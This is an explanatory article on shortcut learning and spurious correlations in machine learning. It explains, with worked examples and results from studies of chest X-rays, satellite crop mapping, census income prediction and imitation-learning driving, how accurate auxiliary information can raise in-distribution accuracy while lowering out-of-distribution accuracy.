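# Shortcut learning and spurious correlations: why correct auxiliary knowledge can raise in-distribution accuracy and lower out-of-distribution accuracy

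## What are shortcuts, spurious features and distribution shift?

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model relies on a cue that merely tends to accompany the right answer, so it answers correctly on data that resemble its training data but wrongly on other data. An image classifier may identify cows by the grass around them and then miss a cow on a beach. Researchers also call the problem spurious correlation, dataset bias or the Clever Hans effect. It matters most when conditions change between training and use, such as when a model trained at one hospital is used at another. It can even arise when developers give a model extra information that is true.

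### A pneumonia classifier and the hospitals behind its scans

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. Their 158,323 scans came from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Their main score was the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking). A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai scans together scored 0.931 on new scans from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on scans from Indiana, which were not in its training data.

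The network scored 0.931 only when the test mixed scans from the two hospitals. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai scans alone and 0.733 on NIH scans alone. Networks trained at just one of these hospitals did about as well on that hospital's scans (0.802 and 0.750). The mixed test was easier because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's scans were labeled as pneumonia, against 1.2% of NIH's, so a network that could tell the hospitals apart could rank the scans fairly well without using any information about the lungs. When Zech and colleagues ranked the scans by hospital alone, they got an AUC of 0.861.

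A separate network, trained only to identify the hospital, was right on more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai scans. Among other cues, it detected a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. The token was hardly necessary, since most regions of an NIH scan were enough on their own to identify the source with near certainty. The direct evidence for the token comes from this network, although retellings often say that the pneumonia network detected it. The evidence that the pneumonia network used information about the hospital comes from the scores above and one further experiment.

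For that experiment, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, new scans from these two hospitals | AUC, Indiana scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
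| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on scans from their training hospitals, and the further their Indiana scores fell behind. The Indiana scans were the same in every row, so harder cases there cannot explain the pattern. The gap between the training hospitals and Indiana is statistically significant in all four unequal rows. The absolute fall at Indiana, from 0.732 to as little as 0.641, is less certain, because only 39 Indiana scans showed pneumonia and the margins of error overlap. Although the original pooled network relied on the hospital, it scored higher in Indiana than either single-hospital network did (0.725 and 0.756), so adding data can help a model even when it also introduces a shortcut.

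### The basic vocabulary

A distribution here is the process that generates pairs of an input x (a scan) and a label y (pneumonia or not), each with some frequency. In-distribution (ID) data come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different one, such as another hospital, region or time. ID accuracy and OOD accuracy are a model's accuracy on each kind of data. The 0.931 is an ID score and the 0.815 is an OOD score.

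Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given N training examples, it looks for the model f with the lowest average error,

(1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ measures how wrong the prediction f(xᵢ) is for the true label yᵢ. The formula contains no term for why a prediction is right. A lung and a metal token count equally if they lower the average equally.

A core feature is one whose relation to the label holds in every setting of interest. The cloudy patches of an infected lung are roughly such a feature. A spurious feature predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label can change. *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey by Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), uses the term in a similar way. It calls correlations with backgrounds, textures and secondary objects "spurious" because they tend to change when real-world data shift.

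A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on spurious features, so it works in-distribution and fails out-of-distribution. The standard account, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), classifies decision rules by which data they work on. Many possible rules fail even on the training data. Overfitted rules work on the training data but fail on new examples from the same distribution. Shortcuts work on those new examples too, but fail when the distribution changes. The intended solution still works after the distribution changes.

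To illustrate the difference, they trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing once the researchers controlled for position, because it had learned to use the objects' positions, not their shapes. At least three rules fit the training pictures (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and nothing in those pictures shows that shape is the intended one. An ordinary test on held-out data cannot expose the problem. Zech and colleagues stopped training when performance on held-out scans levelled off, which is the usual guard against overfitting, and still got networks that relied on which hospital a scan came from.

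Researchers have not agreed on terms. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that several research communities study the same problem under different names and mostly cite their own members. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers lack a common formal definition of a shortcut feature.

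### Two kinds of shift

Distributions can change in different ways, and the difference matters a good deal for what a model can safely rely on.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, P(y | x), stays the same. Suppose that a disease affects 2% of patients under 60 and 8% of older patients at every clinic. If older patients make up 20% of one clinic's patients and 70% of another's, the overall rate is 3.2% at the first and 6.2% at the second. A model that has learned the two age-specific rates still estimates risk correctly at both clinics.

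Under conditional shift, the relation between a feature and the label changes. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) gives a toy example of short reviews in which pizza tends to get praise and sushi tends to get complaints. A number α between −1 and 1 sets the strength of this tendency. Reviews that praise pizza and reviews that criticise sushi each make up (1 + α)/4 of the total, while reviews that criticise pizza and reviews that praise sushi each make up (1 − α)/4. A rule that looks only at the dish and guesses "positive" for pizza and "negative" for sushi is right with probability (1 + α)/2, which is 90% when α is 0.8. Among reviewers with the opposite tastes, where α is −0.8, the same rule is right 10% of the time.

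In the pizza example, the whole sentence still determines the label as before, since "delicious" is praise in both groups, and only the link between one feature and the label has changed. Sometimes the label's relation to the entire input changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of sorting news articles into local and world news, where the right label for the same article depends on where the newspaper is. Both examples count as conditional shift, though the literature often calls the newspaper example "concept shift". *TAFFY* (2026) uses "conditional shift" differently, to mean that the inputs change within each class while the class proportions stay fixed.

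### Environments and groups

An environment is a source or setting of data within which the relations are fixed. Delzer and Bender describe it as a subset of data that shares its own data-generating process. A hospital can be one environment, but it can also contain several. A network that Zech and colleagues trained on Mount Sinai's portable scans correctly identified every time whether a scan came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers and had different pneumonia rates (41.1% and 32.8%). A model's performance can also drop on new data from the same institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report that a COVID-19 classifier for chest X-rays scored an AUC of 0.76 on its original data and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution,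 whose collection ended about eleven months later.

Which environments matter depends on how people will use the model. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many scans with that diagnosis show one. As Zech and colleagues point out, a model that relies on the tube might do well at every hospital and still miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and has no tube yet.

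Researchers often have no second environment to test on, so they divide the data they have into groups. In Waterbirds, a common test set, a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures with either water or land in the background. Label and background together define four groups. A model's worst-group accuracy is its lowest accuracy on any group. Suppose that 95% of the pictures show a bird against its usual background, and a model uses only the background. Its average accuracy is 95% and its worst-group accuracy is zero. Worst-group accuracy is useful because overall accuracy, which is a weighted average of the group accuracies, cannot fall below it if a shift changes only how common the groups are.

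### Two meanings of "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation between two variables is spurious when neither causes the other and it arises from coincidence or from a third variable that causes both. Machine-learning researchers seldom use the word this way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, read 287 papers to find out why researchers object to spurious correlations. In 44% of the papers, the reason was that the correlation fails to generalise to new data, and in 36%, that it is irrelevant to the task. Only 4% used a causal definition.

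The two meanings often apply to the same features. Changing "sushi" to "pizza" in a review doesn't change the verdict, so the dish does not cause the label, and its link with the label is also unstable. Eisenstein suggests this overlap is common because non-causal correlations tend to depend on frequencies, such as how many reviewers like pizza, and frequencies vary between settings more readily than the meanings of words do.

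Many spurious correlations are stable, however. The range of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the moon. Changing one would not change the other, so a statistician calls the correlation spurious, but Bell and Wang observe that it is probably stable enough to make predictions with. Many dependable signs in medicine are effects of a disease rather than causes of it, such as the cloudy patch that pneumonia produces on an X-ray. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) therefore counts both causes and effects of the label among the features that can be stable.

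A feature can affect the label and still be unreliable. Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its sentiment, but whether "not" is associated with negative reviews overall depends on how often people write "not good" and how often they write "not bad", which can differ between collections of text. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that such features are more common in language tasks than features with no effect on the label. The earlier definitions of core and spurious features are based on how stable a feature's relation to the label is, because a model that has to work after a shift depends on that stability.

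### True information that makes a model worse

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes between spurious correlations that arise from faulty sampling and those that exist in the world. A photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an example of the first kind. Water backgrounds are an example of the second, since waterbirds do spend more time on water. The background is spurious only because the task is to classify the bird by its own characteristics, and a duck photographed in a field should still be classified as a waterbird.

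This is why the truth of a piece of information does not settle whether it will help. Auxiliary knowledge means anything true that a learner receives beyond its basic inputs and labels. It comes in four main forms:

- Extra input variables, such as the name of the hospital alongside each scan.
- More labelled data, such as correctly diagnosed scans from a second hospital. (Other researchers have since tested this directly on combined chest X-ray datasets.)
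- Logical rules that the model's predictions must obey, such as "if the light is red or someone is crossing, the car must stop".
- Knowledge from pretraining, meaning the facts and associations that a model absorbs from large general collections of text or images before it meets the task at hand.

All four can do harm, even though it seems that a model should be able to set aside a true fact, as a person can. In the pneumonia study, the hospital rates were accurate for the training scans, and using them raised the networks' scores on new scans from the same hospitals. In Indiana, the relation between a scan's origin and its diagnosis was different, so the rates did not help, and the networks that had relied on them most had the lowest scores.

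## How can a true fact make predictions worse after a shift?

Adding a variable cannot raise the lowest achievable error in predicting a label, because someone who has the best rule for the original variables can keep using it and ignore the new one.

Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues (2012), in *Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features*, wrote the argument out for two diseases and a list of signs that an animal either shows or does not. Take all animals with one particular combination of signs. Let a be the probability that an animal has this combination and disease 1, and b the same for disease 2. The best rule picks the likelier disease, so this combination contributes min(a, b) to the error. Now add a sign that appears in a share c of animals with disease 1 and a share d of those with disease 2, independently of the other signs. The combination splits in two, and its contribution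 becomes

min(ac, bd) + min(a(1 − c), b(1 − d)).

This sum is at most ac + a(1 − c) = a and at most bd + b(1 − d) = b, so it is at most min(a, b). In one of their examples, 30% of the animals have disease 1, so always guessing disease 2 gives an error of 30%. Using one sign lowers the error to 22%, and adding a second lowers it to 12.3%.

The argument assumes a learner who knows all these probabilities. A learner with limited data has to estimate them, and each new variable adds more to estimate. Kuncheva and colleagues mention the "peaking phenomenon", in which error starts to rise once there are too many features, even on data from the training distribution. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, likewise sets overfitting aside when he says that extra predictors cannot raise the error rate.

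The argument has a more basic gap when applied to OOD accuracy, because it compares rules under a single distribution. An extra variable also cannot make the best rule for the shifted distribution less accurate. But after the shift the model still uses the rule that was best in training, and the argument puts no limit on that rule's error under any other distribution.

### A cue whose reliability changes

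Suppose two labels are equally likely. A core cue indicates the right label 75% of the time and an auxiliary cue 90% of the time, independently given the label. Only the auxiliary cue is right in 22.5% of cases (0.9 × 0.25), and only the core cue is right in 7.5% (0.1 × 0.75). The auxiliary cue is therefore right three times out of four when the cues disagree, so the best rule is to always follow it. That rule is 90% accurate, compared with 75% for the core cue alone.

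After a shift, the auxiliary cue is right with probability q, while the core cue is still right 75% of the time. The learned rule still follows the auxiliary cue, so its accuracy is q.

| q after the shift | Learned rule | Core cue alone | Best possible rule using both cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (no shift) | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 75% |
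| 0.1 | 10% | 75% | 90% |

The auxiliary cue lowers accuracy whenever q is below 0.75. At q = 0.6 it still predicts better than chance, but the model follows it over the other cue, which is now more accurate. The last column never falls below 75%, as follows from the argument about extra information. At q = 0.1, reversing the auxiliary cue would give 90% accuracy, but nothing in the training data indicates that the model should reverse it.

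Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, analyse the same set-up in an abstract version of Colored-MNIST, a test in which a model sorts handwritten digits into low and high and the digits' colour happens to predict the answer. The model learns from two environments. Shape gives the wrong answer 25% of the time in both, while colour gives the wrong answer 10% of the time in one and 20% in the other. Ordinary training produces a rule whose answer always matches the colour, so the rule is wrong 90% of the time in a third environment where colour is wrong that often. The paper also measures loss, defined as half the squared difference between the prediction and a label of −1 or 1. In the third environment, the trained rule has a loss of 0.985, compared with 0.375 for a rule based on shape alone and 0.5 for one that always outputs zero.

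They also try a case where shape is the stronger cue. Shape is wrong 10% of the time, while colour is wrong 20% or 25% of the time in training. The model's yes-or-no answers follow shape, so its accuracy stays at 90% when the colours are reversed. Using colour as well as shape lowers the loss in training from 0.18 to 0.15 and 0.16, but raises it to 0.28 after the reversal, because the model gives too much probability to the wrong answer when colour supports it. Anyone who uses the model's confidence, for example to decide which patients to examine first, would be worse off even though accuracy stays the same.

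Hand shows a comparable decline at a large UK bank, using data on 92,258 customers who took out two-year personal loans between 1993 and 1997. An unchanged rule for predicting defaults, built just before this period, made more mistakes as time passed. Hand also built a decision tree and a simple linear rule from 5,000 customers. The tree did better at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. The bank could first have used the tree at about that point, because it needs two years to find out which loans went bad. Hand quotes a warning from Hoadley, another statistician, not to "make any variable dominant", because a variable's relationships may change. The best rule in the two-cue example makes one variable dominant. The bank data do not separate changes in who applied for loans from changes in what predicted default, so it is unclear which kind of shift caused the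 decline.

### A relation that never changes

A true fact can also do harm when its relation to the label stays exactly the same. Suppose that

y = x + z₁ + 0·z₂ + noise,

where y is a number to predict, x is the basic input, and z₁ and z₂ are auxiliary variables. All the variables are independent and average zero, and the noise has variance 1. In training, z₁ and z₂ also have variance 1. A learner has n = 100 examples and estimates the coefficients by least squares, the standard method of fitting a line.

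If the learner leaves out z₁ and z₂, it misses z₁'s contribution, and its average squared error rises by the variance of z₁, which is 1.0. If it includes them, it must estimate two more coefficients. Each estimate is typically off by about 1/√100, or 0.1, which adds about 0.01 to the squared error, so the two together add about 0.02. (These figures are to leading order and ignore the coefficient of x, which adds 0.01 or 0.02 in either case if x has variance 1.) Including the auxiliary variables therefore makes in-distribution error much lower.

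If the variance of z₂ rises to 400, its typical size becomes 20. The equation still holds and z₂ still has no effect on y, but the learner's estimate of its coefficient is not exactly zero. If the estimate is 0.1, a z₂ value of 20 shifts the prediction by 2 and adds 4 to the squared error. Using the auxiliary variables now adds about 4 to the average squared error, while leaving them out still adds 1. The two errors are equal when the variance of z₂ is 99.

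The general formula appears in Hou and Zheng (2026), in *Target-Aware Linear Regression Under Distribution Shift*. With an intercept in the model, the expected squared error on the new distribution is

σ² + (σ²/n) [1 + tr(Σ_T Σ_S⁻¹) + (μ_T − μ_S)ᵀ Σ_S⁻¹ (μ_T − μ_S)],

apart from terms that shrink faster than 1/n. Here σ² is the noise variance, and μ and Σ are the means and covariances of the inputs in training (S) and in use (T). For uncorrelated inputs, the term with "tr" adds up each input's variance in use divided by its variance in training. The last term covers changes in the averages. If z₂ kept a variance of 1 but its average moved from 0 to 20, that would also cost about 4.

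The new values do not have to be extreme, because only the ratio of variances matters. A variable with a standard deviation of 0.05 in training and 1 in use gives the same ratio of 400. Altitude could vary this way for a model trained on farms in a flat region and then used in the hills.

### The linear model of Xie and colleagues

The regression example simplifies a construction from Xie, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *In-N-Out*. They have in mind tasks such as identifying crops from satellite images, where x is the image, y is the target, and z is cheap auxiliary information such as climate data. Their model is

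w = B\*x,

y = θ_wᵀw + θ_uᵀu + ε,

z = A\*w + C\*u.

Here w is a short summary of the image, u stands for influences that the image does not show, and ε is noise with variance σ². The matrices A\*, B\* and C\* and the coefficients θ are fixed. A shift can change the distributions of x and u, but not the equations.

Auxiliary information helps here because u affects both y and z. If z has as many components as u, then u = C\*⁻¹(z − A\*B\*x), so a model given both x and z can recover the information that the image lacks.

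Proposition 1 guarantees this with high probability when the training set is large enough. It assumes that x and u are bounded, that the noise is well behaved, and that σ_u², the variance u contributes to y in training, is above zero. Then for every δ > 0 there is an N such that, with N or more training examples, the model that uses z has, with probability at least 1 − δ, a lower ID error than the model that ignores z. The model that ignores z has an error of at least σ_u² + σ². The model that uses z has an error of at most σ²(1 + cd/n), where c is a constant, d is the number of inputs in x, and n is the number of training examples. This bound approaches σ² as n grows.

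In Example 1, x is uniform between −1 and 1, and u = (u₁, u₂) is uniform in a disc of radius 1. Set z₁ = x + u₁, z₂ = u₂ and y = x + u₁ + ε. Then y is z₁ plus noise, and z₂ is irrelevant. In the test distribution, u₂ is uniform between −R and R. The expected error of the model that uses z is at least σ²(1 + cR²/3), for some positive c that does not depend on R. R does not affect the model that ignores z, so the model that uses z does worse when R is large enough. The noise is essential, because without it least squares would find the zero coefficient on z₂ exactly.

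Xie and colleagues say the danger is a shift in the relation between the extra inputs and the target. That description fits the two-cue example better than their own Example 1, where the equation linking y to x and z stays the same and all the harm comes from magnified estimation error. Either mechanism might explain their results on face photographs and satellite data, where extra inputs could also raise ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy.

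### What more training data can and cannot fix

In Example 1, Xie and colleagues choose R after they know n. They therefore show that for every number of training examples, however large, some test distribution makes z harmful, but not that a single test distribution keeps z harmful however many examples the learner has.

In the regression example, a model that uses z₁ and z₂ has an error of (1 + V)/n, where V is the variance of z₂ after the shift. A model that leaves them out has an error of 1.0, whatever the value of V.

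| Training examples | V = 1 | V = 400 | V = 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 4.01 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.40 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.04 | 4.0 |

Every row includes a shift severe enough to make the auxiliary variables harmful. But the penalty in each column falls in proportion to n and eventually drops below 1.0.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a version of this for a wide class of models. Maximum likelihood picks the parameters that make the training data most probable, and least squares is a special case. For a fixed test distribution and enough data, its excess error is at most a constant times

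Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) log(d/δ) / n,

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Here d is the number of parameters, and I_S and I_T measure how sensitive the model's fit is to those parameters on training and test inputs. The trace does the same job as the ratio of variances in the regression example. Ge and colleagues also prove that no other method trained on the same data can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case, so the magnified error is not a quirk of least squares.

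The guarantee is stronger when the inputs are bounded. An appendix to *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) covers linear regression with inputs that never exceed a fixed size and that vary in every direction during training. A single sample size is then enough for the guarantee to hold on every test distribution within that bound, because a bounded input limits how much a small coefficient error can change the prediction. The result doesn't apply to Example 1, where R can grow without limit.

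All these guarantees need a model of the right form. Suppose that y equals z², and a learner fits a straight line to values of z spread evenly between 0 and 1. Even with unlimited data from that range, it finds the line z − 1/6. This line is quite accurate within the range, but at z = 10 it predicts 9.8, when the true value is 100. Hand makes the same point about medicine. A diagnostic rule built in one clinic carries over to others if its inputs include everything that predicts the disease, its form can represent the true relation, and patient selection depends only on those inputs. He thinks it would be risky to claim confidently that the first two conditions hold.

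### Three senses of "correct"

Calling auxiliary information "correct" can mean three different things, each of which allows a different kind of harm.

People who call a fact true may mean that someone recorded it accurately. For example, the scan did come from Mount Sinai, or z₂ was 0.7. But an accurately recorded variable may be unrelated to the label, and a small sample can make the two look correlated. Bell and Wang give the example of a correlation between the phase of the tide and air pollution that arises only from sampling error. Using an accurately recorded variable can therefore raise even the ID error. In the regression example, dropping z₂ and keeping z₁ would lower the error by 0.01 before the shift and by about 4 after it.

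They may mean that the variable is truly correlated with the label in training, so that more data from the same source would confirm the link. Such a variable cannot hurt ID accuracy once the learner has enough data and a suitable model. It can still cause all the harm in the two-cue example, where more training data would not help because the best rule for an infinite training set also follows the 90% cue. Eisenstein argues that identifying dangerous correlations requires knowledge of the subject.

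The strictest meaning is that the relation is stable everywhere. Kamath and colleagues require the average label, given the features, to be the same in every environment. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) uses a similar test, and notes that mixing spurious directions into a stable set of features can make the relation depend on the environment. Stability is therefore a property of a set of features, not of each feature separately, as with the whole sentence and the dish in the pizza reviews.

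Stability rules out the harm in the two-cue example, provided that it holds for all the features the model uses, taken together. A shift can still magnify estimation error, though more data will shrink that error for any fixed shift. A model with the wrong form can also still make errors, which more data may not reduce. Kamath and colleagues' condition applies only to feature values that occur in both environments, so a model can still learn the wrong response to values absent from training.

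### When rules that use few features transfer

One way to limit these risks is to use fewer features. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove when this works. Suppose that a true rule f determines every label and depends on at most k of the p available features. A learner looks for a rule h that also uses at most k features and gets every training example right. Let A be the set of features that f or h uses, which has at most 2k members. The theorem requires a number of training examples n of at least

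C · (VC + k log p)/ε · log(1/(δε)),

where C is a constant and VC is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of rules is. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every such h agrees with f on at least a share 1 − ε of cases, in every test distribution where the features in A have the same joint distribution as in training. All other features can change in any way at all.

The proof relies on the fact that whether h and f agree on a case depends only on the features in A. If those features are distributed as before, h and f disagree exactly as often after the shift as they did in training, and standard learning theory bounds that rate for the training distribution. The amount of data required grows only logarithmically with the number of available features, so a large pool of irrelevant features adds little to it.

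The set A has to include the features of h as well as those of f. Aaronson and colleagues show why with an example that has two features, each 0 or 1. The true label is x₁, and x₂ is 0 throughout training. The rule "x₁, but reversed when x₂ is 1" therefore fits every training example. If x₂ is 1 throughout testing, the rule is always wrong, even though x₁ has not changed. In the regression example, z₂ corresponds to x₂. A fit that gives z₂ a coefficient of exactly zero would not be affected by any change in z₂, but a coefficient of 0.1 is enough to cause the damage.

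A second version of the theorem allows the distributions to differ, as long as anything involving the features in A that is reasonably common in use was at least a fraction r as common in training. This version needs roughly 1/r times as many training examples.

In another experiment, Aaronson and colleagues used US census data from 2024 to train a model to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. They trained it on 81,451 people in California and tested it on 58,797 people in Texas. The data had 711 columns, 287 of them from the features usually chosen for this task. A penalty pushed the model to ignore most columns, and the researchers weakened that penalty step by step. Each score below is the average of two accuracies, one for high earners and one for everyone else.

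| Columns used (average) | New data from California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Up to about 100 columns, adding columns improved predictions in both states. Beyond that, adding more gained at most 0.2 points in California and lost up to 9.5 in Texas. Hand's paper helps explain why the gains ran out so early. If every predictor has a 0.5 correlation with the outcome and with every other predictor, the first accounts for 25% of the outcome's variance, the second for another 8.3% and the third for another 4.2%, because later predictors mostly repeat earlier ones.

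The number of columns does not fully explain the fall in accuracy in Texas. The average count rose only from 701 to 702 between the two weakest penalties, yet accuracy fell from 79.0% to 77.3%. A weaker penalty also allows larger coefficients, which may explain some of the drop. Aaronson and colleagues present the result as an association. They compared the states one column at a time, whereas the theorem concerns the joint distribution of all the relevant features, and nobody knows which features the true rule uses.

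Preferring rules that use few features also does not separate core features from spurious ones. In the two-cue example, the rule that follows the auxiliary cue and the rule that follows the core cue each use one feature. For labels that no rule predicts perfectly, Aaronson and colleagues have a version of the theorem that limits the error in use to (opt + λ)/r + ε. Here opt is the lowest training error of any rule in the class, and λ is the lowest sum of training and test error that a single rule achieves. If the auxiliary cue becomes worthless (q = 0.5), opt is 0.1, λ is 0.5 and r is 0.6, so the theorem allows an error of 100%. Comparing the states one feature at a time would give no warning either, since each cue still points to each label half of the time.

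## What happens when true facts are added as extra inputs?

Xie and colleagues tested their theory on two kinds of satellite data and on photographs of celebrities. For each task, they compared a baseline model that received only the basic input with an "aux-inputs" model that also received accurate auxiliary information.

- Cropland: the input is a satellite photo of 50 by 50 pixels, and the model decides whether cropland covers most of it. The auxiliary information is the photo's coordinates and some extra light bands that help to reveal vegetation. The training data come from Iowa, Missouri and Illinois, and the OOD test data from Indiana and Kentucky.
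- Land cover: the input is a series of satellite measurements of one place over time, and the model picks one of six land types, such as grassland. The auxiliary information is climate data, such as temperature. The training data come from everywhere except Africa, and the OOD test data from Africa.
- CelebA: the model labels the person in a photo as male or female. The auxiliary information is seven yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the person has a beard or wears makeup. The OOD test photos show people in hats.

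The researchers used between 1% and 10% of the available labels and ran each model five times, drawing new labelled examples each time. The ranges below are 90% intervals.

| Task | Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropland | Baseline | 94.5% ± 0.1 | 90.3% ± 0.8 |
| Cropland | Aux-inputs | 95.3% ± 0.2 | 84.2% ± 4.2 |
| Land cover | Baseline | 75.9% ± 0.3 | 58.3% ± 1.9 |
| Land cover | Aux-inputs | 76.6% ± 0.4 | 54.8% ± 2.0 |
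| CelebA | Baseline | 90.5% ± 0.9 | 72.6% ± 1.4 |
| CelebA | Aux-inputs | 92.4% ± 0.3 | 77.4% ± 1.3 |

Cropland is the clearest case of harm. Adding the auxiliary inputs raised accuracy by less than a point in the training states and lowered it by about six points in the new ones. Land cover has the same pattern, but the two OOD intervals overlap slightly, so the evidence is weaker. The paper's text gives the land cover drop in OOD accuracy as over 4%, while the figures in its table differ by 3.5 points. On CelebA, the auxiliary inputs raised accuracy both in and out of distribution.

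The coordinates seem to explain the cropland result. When Xie and colleagues supplied the vegetation bands without the coordinates, ID accuracy was about the same as the baseline's and OOD accuracy was 1.5 points higher. Within the three training states, coordinates help because a model can interpolate between places it has seen. But no training example has coordinates in Indiana or Kentucky, so the model has to extrapolate there. This could lower accuracy even if no relation between place and farmland had changed, just as a straight line fitted to part of a curve becomes inaccurate beyond that part. The wide OOD interval fits this explanation, since the training data barely constrain a model's predictions at unfamiliar coordinates.

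Xie and colleagues suspect that the CelebA attributes helped because they are robust. For example, a hat doesn't change what a beard suggests about someone's gender. Across 100 random sets of up to 15 attributes, the sets that gave higher ID accuracy also tended to give higher OOD accuracy (correlation 0.72). But when the researchers added 15 attributes one at a time, some additions raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy, even though the full set improved both.

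A robot's reading of its own position can cause the same problem as map coordinates. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, trained a robot to put a pen in a holder by imitating human operators, always at a table 80 cm high. A model that received camera images and the arm's position succeeded in all 30 attempts at that height, but in none of the 30 at 72 cm or the 30 at 90 cm. A model that received only the images succeeded in all 30 at 80 cm, all 30 at 72 cm and 17 of 30 at 90 cm.

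The position readings were accurate at every height. When the researchers adjusted them to cancel out the change in table height, the first model succeeded every time, so the unfamiliar readings must have caused its failures. Both models had perfect scores at the training height, so those results can't show whether the readings helped there. Leaving out the readings works only if the cameras show enough of the scene. With wider-angle cameras, the images-only model succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts at 90 cm.

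### When a model's own actions cause the shift

Zhao and colleagues created the shift by moving the table. A model that takes actions can also cause a shift, because its actions affect what it observes next.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with an imaginary car. Two identical networks learn to drive by predicting what a human driver did in recorded trips. One sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees only the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The first network can predict most of the braking in the recordings from this light, so it learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, however, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so the network fails to brake for a pedestrian. The second network has less information and drives better.

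Suppose that the driver brakes for one stretch of 20 frames in every 100 frames of video, and that the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. The rule "do what the light shows" disagrees with the driver only when braking starts and when it stops, so it is right on 98% of recorded frames. If a car that follows this rule sets off with the brake released, the light stays off and the car never brakes. Testing the rule on other recordings would not expose the problem, because a human is driving in those too.

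This is a conditional shift. In the recordings, the previous action came from an expert whose reason for it usually still applies a moment later, but in use it came from the model and may have been a mistake. The way an expert responds to a pedestrian is the same in both settings. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly argues that earlier, indirect measurements of a hidden condition may help a model predict what the expert did in the recordings without showing how the expert would act if someone changed the situation.

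To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of several standard control tasks. These included MountainCar (a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the video game Pong, where the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The comparison models had the same design and learned from the same demonstrations, but received random noise in place of the previous action, except in Pong, where they received the ordinary screen.

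All the models predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. The models that were not given the previous action as an input approached the expert's scores on the tasks as demonstrations were added. The models that were given it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the model given the previous action predicted the expert's moves better but played the game worse.

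De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues, which compared two driving models in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Both models saw the road from above, and one also received the car's recent path. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations | 0.834 | 0.989 |
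| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Adding history as an input improved the predictions but cut the distance driven by 46%. The ranges for interventions and collisions overlap, so those differences are less certain. De Haan and colleagues consider the results strong evidence of causal confusion in realistic settings. The comparison does not show which part of the history made the driving worse, whereas in their own experiments they added a single known variable.

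### Finding the real causes by intervention

Recordings may not show whether the light causes the braking or the braking causes the light, but an experiment can. If someone switches the light on and off and the driver's braking does not change, the light does not cause the braking.

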